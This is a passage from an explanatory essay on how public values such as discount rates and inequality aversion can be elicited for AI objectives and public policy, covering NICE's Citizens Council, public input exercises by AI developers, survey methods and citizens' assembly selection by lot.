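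### What NICE did with the advice

NICE put the report out for comment and published the final version in August 2012. Zornoza (2012) reported in *Complicated Math Decides UK Patient Access to New Drugs* that the Council's views were to guide the methods of NICE's advisory committees. Michael Rawlins, then NICE's chair, repeated the Council's advice that NICE should depart from the 3.5% discount rate when costs come early and benefits arrive over a long period.

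But NICE had already made that exception in July, so the Council gave what Charlton calls qualified support to an existing decision. No later change to NICE's discount rates appears to have come from the report. *NICE's Selective Application of Differential Discounting*, a critique of the exception, argues that NICE's apparent motive was to make one children's cancer drug look cost-effective. If so, the Council was helping to justify a rule that NICE had designed for one drug.

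The exception also had a sharp cutoff, which the Council's more flexible approach might have softened. One extra QALY a year for 29 years is worth about 18 QALYs at 3.5%. If a thirtieth year qualifies the treatment for the 1.5% rate, the total rises to about 24.

The public had little chance to examine this rule in NICE's statement of its values. *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles* (Charlton, 2021) compares NICE's 2008 document on social values with its 2020 replacement. The earlier document predated the rule, and the later one largely left it out. A mini-public does little for accountability if people can't find out which value judgements its convener is using.

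### Principles without weights

The Council had avoided numbers before. In early 2008, NICE asked it whether committees should give priority to severe diseases and, if so, whether to include severity in the QALY calculation. NICE's *Quality Adjusted Life Years (QALYs) and the severity of illness* (2008) reports that, at a three-day meeting, members voted 24 to 2 to take severity into account. All 24 wanted committees to consider it alongside the calculation rather than within it.

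According to NICE, the members who opposed numerical weights for severe disease thought that QALYs already reflected severity to some extent, and that more weights would make QALYs harder to understand and might distort them. They also thought a formula would be too rigid, while a committee could respond to each case. NICE later developed such weights despite these objections.

That November, the Council considered when NICE should pay more than usual for a QALY. NICE's *Departing from the threshold* reports that members remained uncertain which other factors should count and how heavily. They hoped the pattern of their votes would help committees decide.

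The Council's 2014 report came closest to addressing inequality aversion. NICE had asked the Council's 30 members which values should guide choices between getting the most benefit from a budget and sharing it fairly. In one case study in NICE (2014), a local council wanted to close a centre for a small number of severely disabled children and spend the money on a playgroup for all children. If members had said how many playgroup places would justify closing the centre, researchers could have estimated how much extra weight the members gave to the disabled children.

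NICE's account gives no such figure. The members concluded that decisions about health and care should respect values such as dignity, honesty, humanity, collective responsibility and everyone's right to health and welfare. They wanted more emphasis on fairness in epidemics and natural disasters, and more on efficiency for non-essential cosmetic surgery. Apart from these exceptions, their list illustrates Steingrüber and Baum's worry about principles that are too weak to regulate anything, because someone could endorse every value on the list whether they wanted to keep the centre or close it.

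The 2011 report was more useful because it specified which way the discount rate should move and for what kinds of treatment. The questions probably explain part of the difference. In 2011 members discussed a specific rate that was already in use, while in 2014 NICE asked them for "societal values". NICE said that the 2014 findings would inform an update of its document on social values, but it later replaced that document without having revised it. The Council last met in 2015. NICE has since consulted the public in other ways, including 14 hours of workshops in late 2023 where 56 people discussed how it should choose topics for its guidance.

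The Council could leave weights to NICE's committees because their members would review each treatment before deciding. An AI planner has no such committee unless its designers add one. If citizens tell the designers to "take severity into consideration", the designers have to turn that into a number or a rule before the system runs, which means making the judgement that the citizens wanted to keep flexible.

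### Public input into AI systems

AI developers have run public exercises with many more people, but mostly about how chatbots and AI agents should behave. An agent is a system that acts for its user, for example by booking a flight.

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 people to help write a constitution for a language model. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* describes it as an attempt to capture the public's values. Participants proposed short statements and voted on them online, so the exercise was closer to an open survey than to a mini-public, and it produced principles rather than weights.

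Steingrüber and Baum distinguish how a model is given values from who chooses them. Training a model on a constitution gives it values, but the method is democratic only if the public decides what the constitution contains.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, consulted the public in 2025 on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot. They ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their rankings. They also scored criteria for judging the answers and wrote some of their own.

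OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed mainly about politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches public opinion, since OpenAI had trained the ranking model on data about human preferences.

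Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. It also acknowledged that participants had judged answers without weighing one principle against another, and that they needed more time to deliberate. The numbers collected in the exercise were scores for criteria about particular answers, and none set a trade-off for the whole system.

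A forum in November 2025 gave people more opportunity to deliberate. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a deliberative poll on AI agents with 503 people from the United States and India. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft were involved. Academics and non-profit groups checked the briefing materials for balance, and participants questioned experts and talked in small groups online.

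Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks but were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to these uses with safeguards, such as requiring an agent to get approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms instead of guessing, and they consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

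The published findings are preferences and conditions rather than parameter values, but designers could use some of them to rule values out. In Heitzig and Potham's example of a person who sometimes gives the wrong order, a discount factor of 0.9 makes the system obey without asking. If the order concerned someone's savings, the participants' preference for requiring approval would count against 0.9. It wouldn't help a designer choose between 0.99 and 0.999, because the system asks for confirmation at both.

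### Who has the last word

None of these exercises seems to have required the developer to follow the result. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that staff from across its departments approve the final text and that public feedback is one source of changes. Meta presents the forum on agents as a way for companies to understand what people expect, and does not promise to act on the findings. After an earlier forum, a Meta representative told Democracy Technologies that the company's commitment was "very real" but that it was still working out how to use such input.

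A developer can have sensible reasons to keep the final decision. OpenAI's reviewers considered risks that participants couldn't see in individual conversations, such as whether a more permissive rule would make mass manipulation easier. Consultation can also improve a developer's judgement even if the results aren't binding. But if the reason for consulting people is that they have a right to influence the decision, leaving the developer free to ignore them largely defeats that purpose.

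A developer could use both kinds of knowledge by sharing the decision. Experts could identify a range of defensible values, such as a δ between 0 and 1% a year, and explain their practical effects. The developer could promise to use whatever value a mini-public chose from that range. Experts would have considerable influence because they set the range, but the citizens' choice within it would matter too.

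A binding promise would not be enough if the developer also controlled the question and the evidence. OpenAI noted that the requests it had selected shaped the answers it received. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026), which is about how fast companies should develop the most powerful systems, calls for a citizens' assembly on AI that is independent of both AI companies and national governments. It argues that a company can't reassure its rivals with evaluators it has engaged, using risk thresholds it has defined. Residents of a poor district would have similar reason for doubt if a water company wrote the only briefing on how its planning system should treat them.

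## Whether people can turn a moral judgement into a number

The members of NICE's Citizens Council said that choosing discount rates was beyond their competence. That fits Mintz-Woo's view that only people who have worked with a model have a feel for its parameters. Defenders of public involvement reply that nobody needs to pick the number directly. Most people have never heard of the elasticity of marginal utility (η), but they can say whether a particular tax rise would be worth its cost, and an analyst can work out which η matches their answers.

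### The leaky bucket

The economist Arthur Okun posed the best-known question of this kind in 1975. If a government carries money from a richer person to a poorer one in a leaky bucket, how much can leak before the transfer stops being worth making?

Analysts can run Millner and Heal's calculation backwards, from the loss a person would accept to her η. If the richer person has twice the poorer person's income, the transfer breaks even when

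2^η = 1/(1 − loss)

Accepting a loss of up to 50% implies an η of 1, and accepting up to 75% implies an η of 2. The person answering doesn't have to know what η is.

The calculation assumes that people allow for how unequal the two incomes are. If the richer person has four times the income, accepting a loss of up to 75% implies an η of only 1. A respondent who would accept a loss of up to half whatever the incomes has an η of 1 when the richer person has twice the income and 0.5 when the richer person has four times the income, so no single value describes her answers.

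Pirttilä and Uusitalo (2007), in *Leaky Bucket in the Real World*, mailed a version of the question to a random sample of 3,000 people in Finland, 45% of whom replied. The proposal was to tax the richest tenth, whose incomes were about four times those of the poorest tenth, and spend the money on the poorest. Depending on the version, €50, €25, €6 or €1.50 of each €100 would reach them.

The same people also chose between two sets of wages, one more equal and the other with a higher average. In one version, the more equal set paid a low, a middle and a high earner €1,570, €2,340 and €3,480 a month, and the other paid them €1,280, €2,580 and €5,190. Within each questionnaire, the same value of η would make someone indifferent between the two options in both questions.

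| Amount of each €100 that arrives | η at which both questions break even | Supported the transfer | Preferred the more equal wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50 | 0.5 | 29.6% | 71.7% |
| €25 | 1 | 28.6% | 66.0% |
| €6 | 2 | 23.1% | 60.7% |
| €1.50 | 3 | 23.5% | 58.2% |

More people opposed the transfer than supported it even when €50 arrived, which puts the median η below 0.5. Most people preferred the more equal wages even in the last version, which puts the median above 3. If a government used these answers in the Ramsey rule, with δ at zero and growth at 2%, the transfer answers would give a discount rate below 1% and the wage answers a rate above 6%. A benefit of $1 million due in 100 years would be worth more than $369,000 today at the lower rate and less than $3,000 at the higher one.

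Pirttilä and Uusitalo suggest that people may support fair wages but object to giving money to those who don't work. The loss was also easier to see in the transfer question, while in the wage question respondents had to work it out. The share of money lost made surprisingly little difference. Nearly a quarter of respondents supported the transfer when 98.5% of the money would disappear, so some of them were probably saying that the rich should pay more tax, whatever happened to the money. Still, answers to both questions helped to predict what people thought about taxes and benefits, so they weren't random.

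### Asking for the weights themselves

Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, asked people for the weights directly. They told 2,068 people in the UK to suppose that raising someone's life satisfaction from 2 to 3 out of 10 was worth 100, and asked what each higher step was worth. The median answer fell to 49 for the step from 9 to 10. Together, the answers gave an inequality aversion of 0.48, but the figure was about zero among people who said the question made no sense to them. People who struggled with the question tended to give every step the same value.

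Cooper and colleagues offered people gambles, also about life satisfaction in Britain, and the answers implied much higher inequality aversion than Layard and Oparina's weights. Under those weights, raising one person's life satisfaction from 2 to 4 is worth less than raising two people from 8 to 10. Under Cooper and colleagues' figures, it is worth as much as raising between 8 and 50 people from 8 to 10, depending on how analysts combine the answers.

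Income studies show a similar gap. Layard and Oparina report that questions about transfers usually give an inequality aversion of 0.1 to 0.5, while comparisons of whole societies give 1 to more than 3. *How does exposure to COVID-19 influence health and income inequality aversion?* also notes that answers to leaky bucket questions imply values close to zero, and that the values are much higher when people choose a society for an imaginary grandchild.

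### Measuring aversion to health inequality in England

Health economists often use a matching method. Respondents learn that the richest fifth of people in England can expect 74 years in full health and the poorest fifth 62. They then choose between two programmes. Programme A adds 7 years for the richest and 3 for the poorest. Programme B adds 3 years for the richest and, at first, 8 for the poorest. Over six more choices, the poorest group's gain under B falls one year at a time to 2. The point where a respondent switches from B to A shows how much total health she would give up for a more equal distribution.

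Suppose she picks B when it gives the poorest 4 years, but A when B gives them 3. Analysts put her break-even point halfway, at 3.5. At that point, B adds 6.5 years across the two groups and A adds 10, so she would give up 3.5 years in total for equality. The analysts then solve for the inequality aversion that makes their formula score both programmes equally, and get 10.95. At that value, a small gain for the poorest fifth counts about 7 times as much as the same gain for the richest, since (74/62)^10.95 is about 7.

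Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016) surveyed 244 people online for *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, and the median respondent gave this answer. Dolan and Tsuchiya had earlier interviewed 130 people in York and obtained a value of 28.9. Cookson, Ali and colleagues (2018), in *E‐learning and health inequality aversion*, got a median of 5.4 from people in York who used an interactive spreadsheet instead of a paper form.

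Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti (2023), in *Aversion to Health Inequality*, used a budget instead of paired choices. Each of 337 people in the UK repeatedly divided resources among three imaginary people, some of whom gained more health from the same resources than others. The median person's inequality aversion was 3.2, but a single estimate from everyone's answers combined was 1.4.

These differences are large enough to change a decision. Robson, Asaria and colleagues discuss two ways of reminding people to attend bowel cancer screening. Reminders to everyone would add 4,000 QALYs per 100,000 people. Reminders aimed at the poorest areas would add 3,850 but narrow the health gap. The targeted reminders are the better option if inequality aversion is above 8.

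| How people answered | Inequality aversion | Weight on a gain to the poorest fifth, relative to the richest | Better reminder scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews in York | 28.9 | 166 | Targeted |
| Online choices, with a video | 10.95 | 7 | Targeted |
| Interactive spreadsheet | 5.4 | 2.6 | Universal |
| Dividing a budget, median person | 3.2 | 1.8 | Universal |
| Dividing a budget, everyone together | 1.4 | 1.3 | Universal |

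A designer can't safely copy any of these numbers into an AI objective that measures something other than health. A value of 10.95 gives a weight of only 7 because 74 years is 1.2 times 62. If one person has twice another's income, the same value gives an extra pound for the poorer person about 2,000 times the weight of an extra pound for the richer one. In Heitzig and Potham's objective, it would correspond to a ξ of about 10. If one person then lost their only bit of choice, no gain to nearly a thousand others with one bit each could make up for it.

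### What the wording changes

In *How robust are value judgements of health inequality aversion?* (2017), Ali, Tsuchiya and colleagues questioned 52 people in discussion groups and 83 online. Cutting the gains in the health questions from years to hours made little difference to the answers. People may have a stable view of how to share out health, or they may look at the ratio between the numbers and ignore the units.

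Describing a real decision had a larger effect. When the discussion groups considered reminder letters for bowel cancer screening instead of an unnamed programme, the share who showed extreme inequality aversion fell by 19 percentage points. The share was 11 to 21 points lower among people who answered online than in the groups, perhaps because people are more reluctant to look uncaring in front of others. The median respondent was averse to inequality in every version.

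People's aversion to health inequality also seems to depend on how the groups are labelled. *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health* (McNamara, Holmes and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 15 UK studies and found generally stronger aversion when the groups differed in wealth or social class than when they had neutral labels. In the study with the strongest aversion under neutral labels, people gave the less healthy group about three times the weight of the healthier one. Aversion may be stronger with "rich" and "poor" labels because people want to make up for low incomes as well as poor health. Most of the matching studies use only those labels, so they can't separate the two aims.

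Rewording the question can even reverse the result. McNamara and colleagues cite a survey in Leicester that asked whether a poor person with a life expectancy of 70 should get priority for treatment over a rich person with a life expectancy of 85. Only 8% said yes. They also found a conflict in the NICE Citizens Council's 2006 votes. About 60% of members wanted to focus resources on the most disadvantaged, but 83% agreed that NICE should focus them where they would do the most for the whole population.

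### Answering for oneself or for society

People may also answer differently when a question is about their own lives. In Cooper and colleagues' survey, most people disliked inequality in society more than risk to themselves. *Risk, Inequality Aversion and Biases Born of Social Position* (2004) found a much smaller difference between the two aversions in a leaky bucket experiment, and concluded that economists make no serious error by treating aversion to inequality as aversion to risk. Given these two results, it is unclear how far a designer can rely on treating them as the same.

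In health policy, the choice of question can affect which treatments look worthwhile, even when people answer sincerely. Researchers score how bad different states of health are by asking people to imagine being in them. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the health economics research organisation OHE, explains that the UK's latest scores are likely to favour treatments that extend life over those that improve its quality. But when researchers ask how the health service should spend money on people near the end of life, many respondents put quality of life first.

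Knowing who will gain also affects people's answers. In Finland, about 40% of people in the poorest tenth supported the transfer, compared with 10% of those in the richest tenth, who would pay for it. The effect was much weaker for the wage question, where the change in people's own pay did not clearly predict their choices.

### Choosing an AI system's principle behind a veil of ignorance

One way to reduce self-interest is the veil of ignorance, John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose rules for a society without knowing their own place in it. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) applied it to an AI assistant in five studies with 2,508 participants.

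Each participant joined a group of four to harvest trees for a bonus. The other three members were really computer programs. Each player had a field, some with many trees and others with few, and an AI assistant could help with the harvest. The participant chose whether the assistant would collect as many trees as possible, by helping players with good fields, or help the players with the worst fields. Some participants knew which field they had, and the rest chose behind the veil, without knowing.

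In four of the five studies, the odds of choosing to help the worst off were roughly two to nine times as high behind the veil as without it. In the second study, the researchers later gave participants a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. Among those who had chosen to help the worst off and would now lose by it, 66% of the veil group repeated their choice, compared with 30% of those who had first chosen without the veil.

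The effect depended on describing the principles in words. In the fifth study, participants saw charts of what each principle would do, but the principles were called only "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the veil had no clear effect. People may need a description of a principle before they think about whether it is fair, so showing them only numbers and charts may not produce neutral answers.

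In the fourth study, participants knew that the other players were programs, but those behind the veil were still more likely to choose to help the worst off. No other person could benefit, so the choice can't simply measure concern for others. Participants may have been protecting themselves against a bad field or following a habit of fairness, which they often mentioned when explaining their choices.

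The experiments also don't give a designer a value for inequality aversion. Participants had two options, and a vote for the worst off shows only that they would accept the particular loss of trees in the game. Researchers could vary the loss to find out how much participants would accept, as in a leaky bucket question. In an interview for Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023), Weidinger and her colleague Iason Gabriel said that such experiments should not settle an AI system's principles on their own, and that researchers would have to gather people's views repeatedly because those views are likely to change.

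### The same person on another day

Most surveys ask each question once, so they can't show whether a respondent would give the same answer on another day. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs appeared in every session. The researchers analysed the answers of 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

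People almost never changed their minds about the easy cases, but in the controversial ones they departed from their own usual answer about 10% to 18% of the time. In the larger study they took longer over these departures, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain them. People changed their minds most often when the two patients were nearly equal according to the participants' own priorities.

The researchers also trained a separate statistical model on each session and used it to predict the person's choice between every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, models of the same person from different sessions made the same prediction for about 80% to 83% of pairs, compared with 73% to 78% for models of two different people. Even models of an imaginary person who always followed the same rule matched on only about 89% of pairs, so part of the disagreement comes from the method. Still,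 an AI system that learned someone's values in one session could make noticeably different decisions from one that learned them in another.

If a person considers two patients nearly equal, a wrong choice between them matters little by her own standards. But the leaky bucket and the matching method are used to find the point where she considers two options equally good, and her answers are least reliable there. Asking more questions helps if the errors are random. In the budget study, each person made 26 allocations, and the researchers allowed for mistakes when they estimated inequality aversion.

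A computer can also use active learning, choosing each question based on earlier answers. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) finds that the method's success depends on what the designers assume about people's preferences, and recommends checking how much answers are likely to vary. If the computer treats an early answer as certain when the person might answer differently another time, it may use the remaining questions on the wrong part of the range of values.

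### Dividing the work

People's judgements of cases contain information, but the number inferred from any one question is unreliable. It therefore makes sense to divide the work. Citizens could judge cases, specialists could infer the parameter from those judgements, and citizens could then see its consequences and change their answers if they don't like them. An economist in Drupp and colleagues' survey wanted a similar process, in which people would try different values and revise their choice in public.

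Cookson and colleagues come closest to testing the last step. They randomly assigned people to a paper questionnaire or a spreadsheet. Of the 29 people who first answered on paper, 75.9% put reducing inequality ahead of any gain in total health. The share fell to 20.7% when they answered again after watching an animated debate between characters with different views of fairness. Another 30 people used the spreadsheet, which showed how each possible answer would affect total health and the gap between rich and poor. In this group, the share was 23.3% even before the video.

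Many people who seemed to reject any trade-off accepted one after more explanation. But the explanations may have influenced their answers. In the video, the character who favoured a compromise was called "pragmatic" and had the last and longest speech. The spreadsheet's slider started at the end that most favoured the rich. After the video, 11 of the 30 people using the spreadsheet gave the poor no priority, compared with one of the 29 who answered on paper. Cookson and colleagues do not claim that the later answers are closer to the truth.

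Whoever designs the display would therefore have a good deal of influence over the parameter. Specialists could limit this influence by starting the slider at random points, letting people with opposing views write the explanations, and asking about the same trade-off in several ways. When someone's answers conflict, specialists could show that person the conflict instead of averaging the answers. A Finn who wants equal wages but rejects the transfer could then explain why she treats the two differently.

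The same procedure could work for Heitzig and Potham's inequality parameter, ξ. Citizens could consider one person who goes from two options to one, and say how many other people would each have to go from two options to four to make up for it. Under the formula, the break-even number is 2^ξ, so an answer of 8 means a ξ of 3, and an answer of 1,000 means a ξ of about 10. Specialists could then show each citizen what an AI system would do at that value, including in cases the citizen hadn't considered.

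### When the formula does not fit

Some people would answer that no number is enough, which no finite ξ can represent. The same problem arises in health surveys. In Robson, Asaria and colleagues' survey, 27% of respondents would let the poorest group gain less if this reduced inequality. *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US* (Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson, 2026) reports the same preference among 41% of the 440 Americans whose answers could be classified. The formula always counts extra health as an improvement, so no level of inequality aversion matches these answers. The median inequality aversion was still 9.1, because a median can be calculated without giving every respondent a value. Publishing a single number hides the fact that these respondents, like the philosophers who refused to give a discount rate, disagree with the formula itself.

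The formula can also fit each survey separately without any single value of inequality aversion fitting them all. Dolan and Tsuchiya asked about a five-year gap in life expectancy, between 73 and 78 years. Their value of 28.9 gives the worse-off group 6.8 times the weight across that gap, but 166 times across the 12-year gap in Robson, Asaria and colleagues' survey. People asked about the 12-year gap gave a weight of about 7. The surveys also differed in other ways, but respondents may have thought that the worse off should count several times as much, whatever the gap. If so, an AI system that used a constant inequality aversion would follow their judgement at one gap and badly distort it at another. Pirttilä and Uusitalo make a similar point about income, calling the assumption of a constant value a possible "straightjacket".

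Forcing people's answers into the formula also discards their reasons. If Finns reject transfers because they think benefits should depend on work, a low inequality aversion, η, reproduces their answer in that survey but would also make a planner give less weight to low-paid workers, whom the Finns wanted to help. Specialists should therefore leave some of the citizens' judgements out of the fitting, test whether the fitted value predicts them, and publish the ones it gets wrong. Citizens need the power to reject the formula as well as the number. If residents say that faster repairs elsewhere can never justify leaving one household without water for a week, the water company can make that a fixed limit in its planning system instead of raising inequality aversion until the system happens to comply.

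## Whether the people asked represent those affected

A water company that lets residents set such a limit has to decide which residents to ask. The household that could lose its water has a stake in the answer, as do the neighbours whose repairs would wait and the people who will rely on the pipes in fifty years. The few hundred people who answer may not resemble the population the company chose. Even if they match it in age and sex, they may not share its values.

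Solving one of these problems does not solve the others. A designer cannot learn what Indians think from even a perfect sample of British adults. A panel with the right number of women and pensioners may still consist mostly of people who like attending public meetings.

### A carbon price from 76 countries

The widest attempt to represent the world's population concerns the social cost of carbon, which is the damage done by emitting one more tonne. Dong and colleagues counted where the researchers behind 323 papers on this cost worked. The United States accounted for 46% of the research and Britain for 20%, while Africa and Latin America contributed none. They saw no reason why people in different countries should read the climate evidence differently, but thought they might well weigh the future differently, so they ran one climate-economy model many times, changing only δ and η.

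For the public's values, they used an existing survey of 76 countries, which hold 85% of the world's people. Respondents said how willing they were to give up something today to gain more later, and how willing they were to take risks. The survey's designers turned these answers into scores for patience and risk-taking.

With the median economist's parameters, the model gives a carbon price of $24 per tonne of carbon. The median country's parameters give $10, and when countries count by population, the median person's give $4. Dong and colleagues concluded that published estimates are too high to represent the world's people. (All these prices are low, partly because the model assumes that societies become less vulnerable to climate change as they grow richer. Stern's parameters give only $49 in it.)

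The main weakness is in turning scores into parameters, because a patience score isn't a discount rate. People's private discount rates would be a poor substitute. *The Paradox of Doom (2025)* cites an analysis of many experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average, compared with about 5% in models of whole economies. A planner who used 33% would give a benefit ten years away less than 6% of the weight of the same benefit today.

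Dong and colleagues instead borrowed a scale from the economists in Drupp and colleagues' survey. Leaving out the most extreme 5% at each end, the economists' values of δ ran from 0 to 4%. Leaving out the same shares of countries, the patience scores ran from −0.43 to 0.68. The researchers gave the most patient country in that range a δ of 0 and the least patient 4%, and drew a straight line between them:

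δ = 2.46 − 3.60 × patience score

A country with a score of 0 gets a δ of about 2.5% a year. Britain gets 0.5%, India 2.9% and Rwanda 4.6%. The formula gives the United States a negative value, which the researchers raised to zero. They converted the risk scores to η in the same way.

The public's answers therefore determine the order of the countries, while the size of the numbers depends on the economists' answers. If the economists' values had run from 0 to 2%, every country's δ would have been half as large. The method would produce the same rates if everyone became more patient by the same amount, so it can't show whether the world as a whole is more patient than economists are.

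The gap between $24 and $10 comes largely from how people are spread between the two ends of the scale. Half the economists chose a δ of 0.5% or less, while the average country is assigned 2.5%. This difference may reflect real differences in values, or only how the survey's designers built the patience score.

Another problem with the $4 figure is that its "median person" depends heavily on a handful of economists. The researchers weighted the economists by the population of their regions to make them represent the world. Only 7% of them, or about 13 people, worked outside Europe and North America, and they represented 86% of humanity. Each counted about 90 times as much as an economist in North America. The weighting raised the top of the scale for δ from 4% to 5%.

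Dong and colleagues tried other conversions, with very different results. When they fitted the scale using only Europe and North America, the average price across all countries rose from $15 to $32, close to the economists' own average of $35. They also tried a survey of cultural attitudes among employees of multinational companies. Weighted by population, it gave an average of $51, because the respondents in China and India were extraordinarily patient. Those respondents worked for foreign-owned firms and were hardly typical of either country.

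### The follow-up with individuals

*The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (Dong, Tol and Wang, 2025) repeated the exercise with 79,273 individuals instead of country averages. The median person's parameters gave a price of $7, but the mean of everyone's prices was about $31 because a minority with very low parameters produced very high prices. Dong and colleagues write that this reverses their 2024 result.

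The reversal depends on using the mean, since half the respondents still had parameters that implied $7 or less. It also depends on the conversion, even more than before. Individual patience scores run from −1.3 to 2.8, a much wider range than that of country averages. The 2024 formula gives a δ of exactly zero to anyone who scores above about 0.68, and these people push the mean up. A slightly different formula would change how many people get zero. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they still can't test whether people who are patient in private decisions are also patient about public ones.

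*Meta-emulation (2025)* gives a third answer. It compares the published carbon prices with two expert surveys and an analysis of people's private discounting, and finds that the literature assumes too much impatience by all three standards. With the economists' values of δ, the median published price is $21 per tonne of carbon too low. Whether published prices are too high or too low for "the public" depends on whom researchers take as its representatives and how they convert the answers. An AI designer who wants the public's δ should avoid a scale already set by other people's opinions.

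### Choosing an assembly by lot

Sortition, or selection by lot, starts with invitations to thousands of people. Usually only 2% to 5% accept, according to *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021).

People who volunteer for citizens' assemblies seldom resemble the wider group invited. Scientific American's *Citizens’ Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy* gives the example of Climate Assembly UK, which the House of Commons commissioned in 2019. The organisers wrote to 30,000 households and got 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats. Of the volunteers, 63% had the highest level of education, compared with 27% of Britons.

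Organisers use quotas to make citizens' assemblies more representative. About 80% of people in Britain live in urban areas, so the organisers of one British assembly gave them 88 of the 110 seats. They set similar quotas for age, sex, region, education, ethnicity and views on climate change.

Quotas make the panel more typical by giving volunteers unequal chances of selection. Suppose a water company writes to 10,000 residents, 3,000 of them graduates. If 240 graduates and 160 others volunteer for 40 seats, a simple draw would give each volunteer a 10% chance and fill about 24 seats with graduates. To match the city's 30% share of graduates, the company reserves 12 seats for them and 28 for everyone else. A graduate's chance falls to 5% (12 ÷ 240), and a non-graduate's rises to 17.5% (28 ÷ 160).

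When a panel must meet several quotas, the method of drawing names also affects each volunteer's chance of being chosen. Older programs chose people one at a time, each time looking for whoever would help fill the quotas. To see what can go wrong, suppose a panel of two must have one woman and one man, and one person under 40 and one over. A younger woman can then serve only with an older man, and an older woman only with a younger man. The table shows each volunteer's chance if the organiser draws a woman at random and then a man who fits, and if the organiser instead uses LEXIMIN, the algorithm that Flanigan and colleagues developed.

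| Volunteers | Chance when the organiser draws a woman first | Chance with LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 younger woman | 10% | 50% |
| 9 older women | 10% | 5.6% |
| 10 younger men | 9% | 5% |
| 10 older men | 1% | 5% |

With the first method, an older man gets a seat only if the organiser draws the one younger woman and then picks him from ten men. LEXIMIN instead builds a collection of whole panels that meet every quota. It gives each panel a probability and adjusts the probabilities until the lowest chance any volunteer has of being selected is as high as possible. It then raises the second-lowest chance as far as it can, and so on. The organiser draws one panel from the collection using these probabilities.

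Flanigan and colleagues tested LEXIMIN on data from ten real assemblies. In nine of them, the older program gave some volunteers almost no chance of a seat. These people mostly had several features that were common among the volunteers. For Climate Assembly UK, the lowest chance was under 0.03%, and LEXIMIN could have raised it to 2.6% with the same quotas. The average chance was 6.4%.

The algorithm can also make the draw easier to check. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers turned LEXIMIN's result into 1,000 numbered panels and used lottery machines to draw the winning panel's three-digit number. Each volunteer could see how many of the 1,000 panels included them.

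LEXIMIN itself contains a normative parameter. It applies extreme inequality aversion to people's chances of selection by always giving priority to the lowest chance, which is why the younger woman in the example is ten times as likely to serve as any man. Flanigan and colleagues' method also works with milder measures of fairness. One of these multiplies everyone's chances together, and would give her a 37% chance and each older man 3.7%. *Maximally Random Sortition (2026)* instead proposes making the choice of panel as random as the quotas allow. A company that convenes a panel to choose its inequality aversion has therefore already applied some level of inequality aversion in picking the members, though that level affects only who gets a seat.

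### What quotas cannot correct

Quotas for single features don't guarantee that a panel represents combinations of features proportionally. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition (2020)* gives the example of a panel that has the right number of women and of young people but too few young women. In the two-seat example, half the panels LEXIMIN draws consist of an older woman and a younger man. Organisers can add quotas for combinations they think important, but they will soon have too few volunteers to fill them all.

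A more serious problem is that willing people may differ from unwilling ones in ways that no quota covers. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition (2024)* describes the ideal behind LEXIMIN as giving every willing participant a fair share of the chance to take part. That ideal does not extend to the 95% or more who never reply.

Suppose half the city's graduates, and half its other residents, think that a burst pipe in fifty years matters as much as one today. If these residents are three times as likely to volunteer as those who disagree, they make up 180 of the 240 graduates among the water company's 400 volunteers, and 120 of the other 160. On average, they will fill 9 of the panel's 12 graduate seats and 21 of its other 28. The panel will match the city exactly on education, but an average of 30 of its 40 members will hold a view that only half the city shares.

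In Austria in 2024, Marlene Engelhorn, an heiress who campaigns against wealth inequality, funded a citizens' assembly on that subject. Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues (2025) studied it in *The Good Council*. The organisers invited 10,000 residents and used the LEXIMIN algorithm to choose 50 members, who spent six weekends discussing wealth and deciding how to give away €25 million. To make it easier to take part, the organisers offered €1,200 per weekend, childcare and interpreters. The members closely matched the population across 35 categories, which covered background and some attitudes.

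The researchers compared volunteers who hadn't won a seat in the assembly with a sample of the public. They scored support for wealth and inheritance taxes from 0 for people who rejected both to 1 for people who wanted both. The public averaged 0.76. After allowing for differences in background, the volunteers scored 0.11 higher. They were also more active in politics. The assembly's members, surveyed after the last weekend, scored 0.14 higher than comparable members of the public.

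Deliberation didn't cause the gap, since members ended up no more supportive of these taxes than the volunteers who weren't selected. But members came to agree on the details, and 87% favoured a wealth tax that exempts the first €1 million. Someone who saw only the result could easily mistake that agreement for what the Austrian public would conclude if it had six weekends to think. The gap may be unusually large here, because an activist's assembly on inequality is likely to attract people who dislike inequality. Also, only some of the unselected volunteers agreed to take part in the study, and they may have been the keenest.

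Talukder and Paulis, in *Reconsidering Diversity*, found the same pattern outside Austria when they compared members of mini-publics in Luxembourg, Britain and Poland with the general population. Members were more interested in politics whatever their social background, and politically engaged people held distinct views on the topics discussed.

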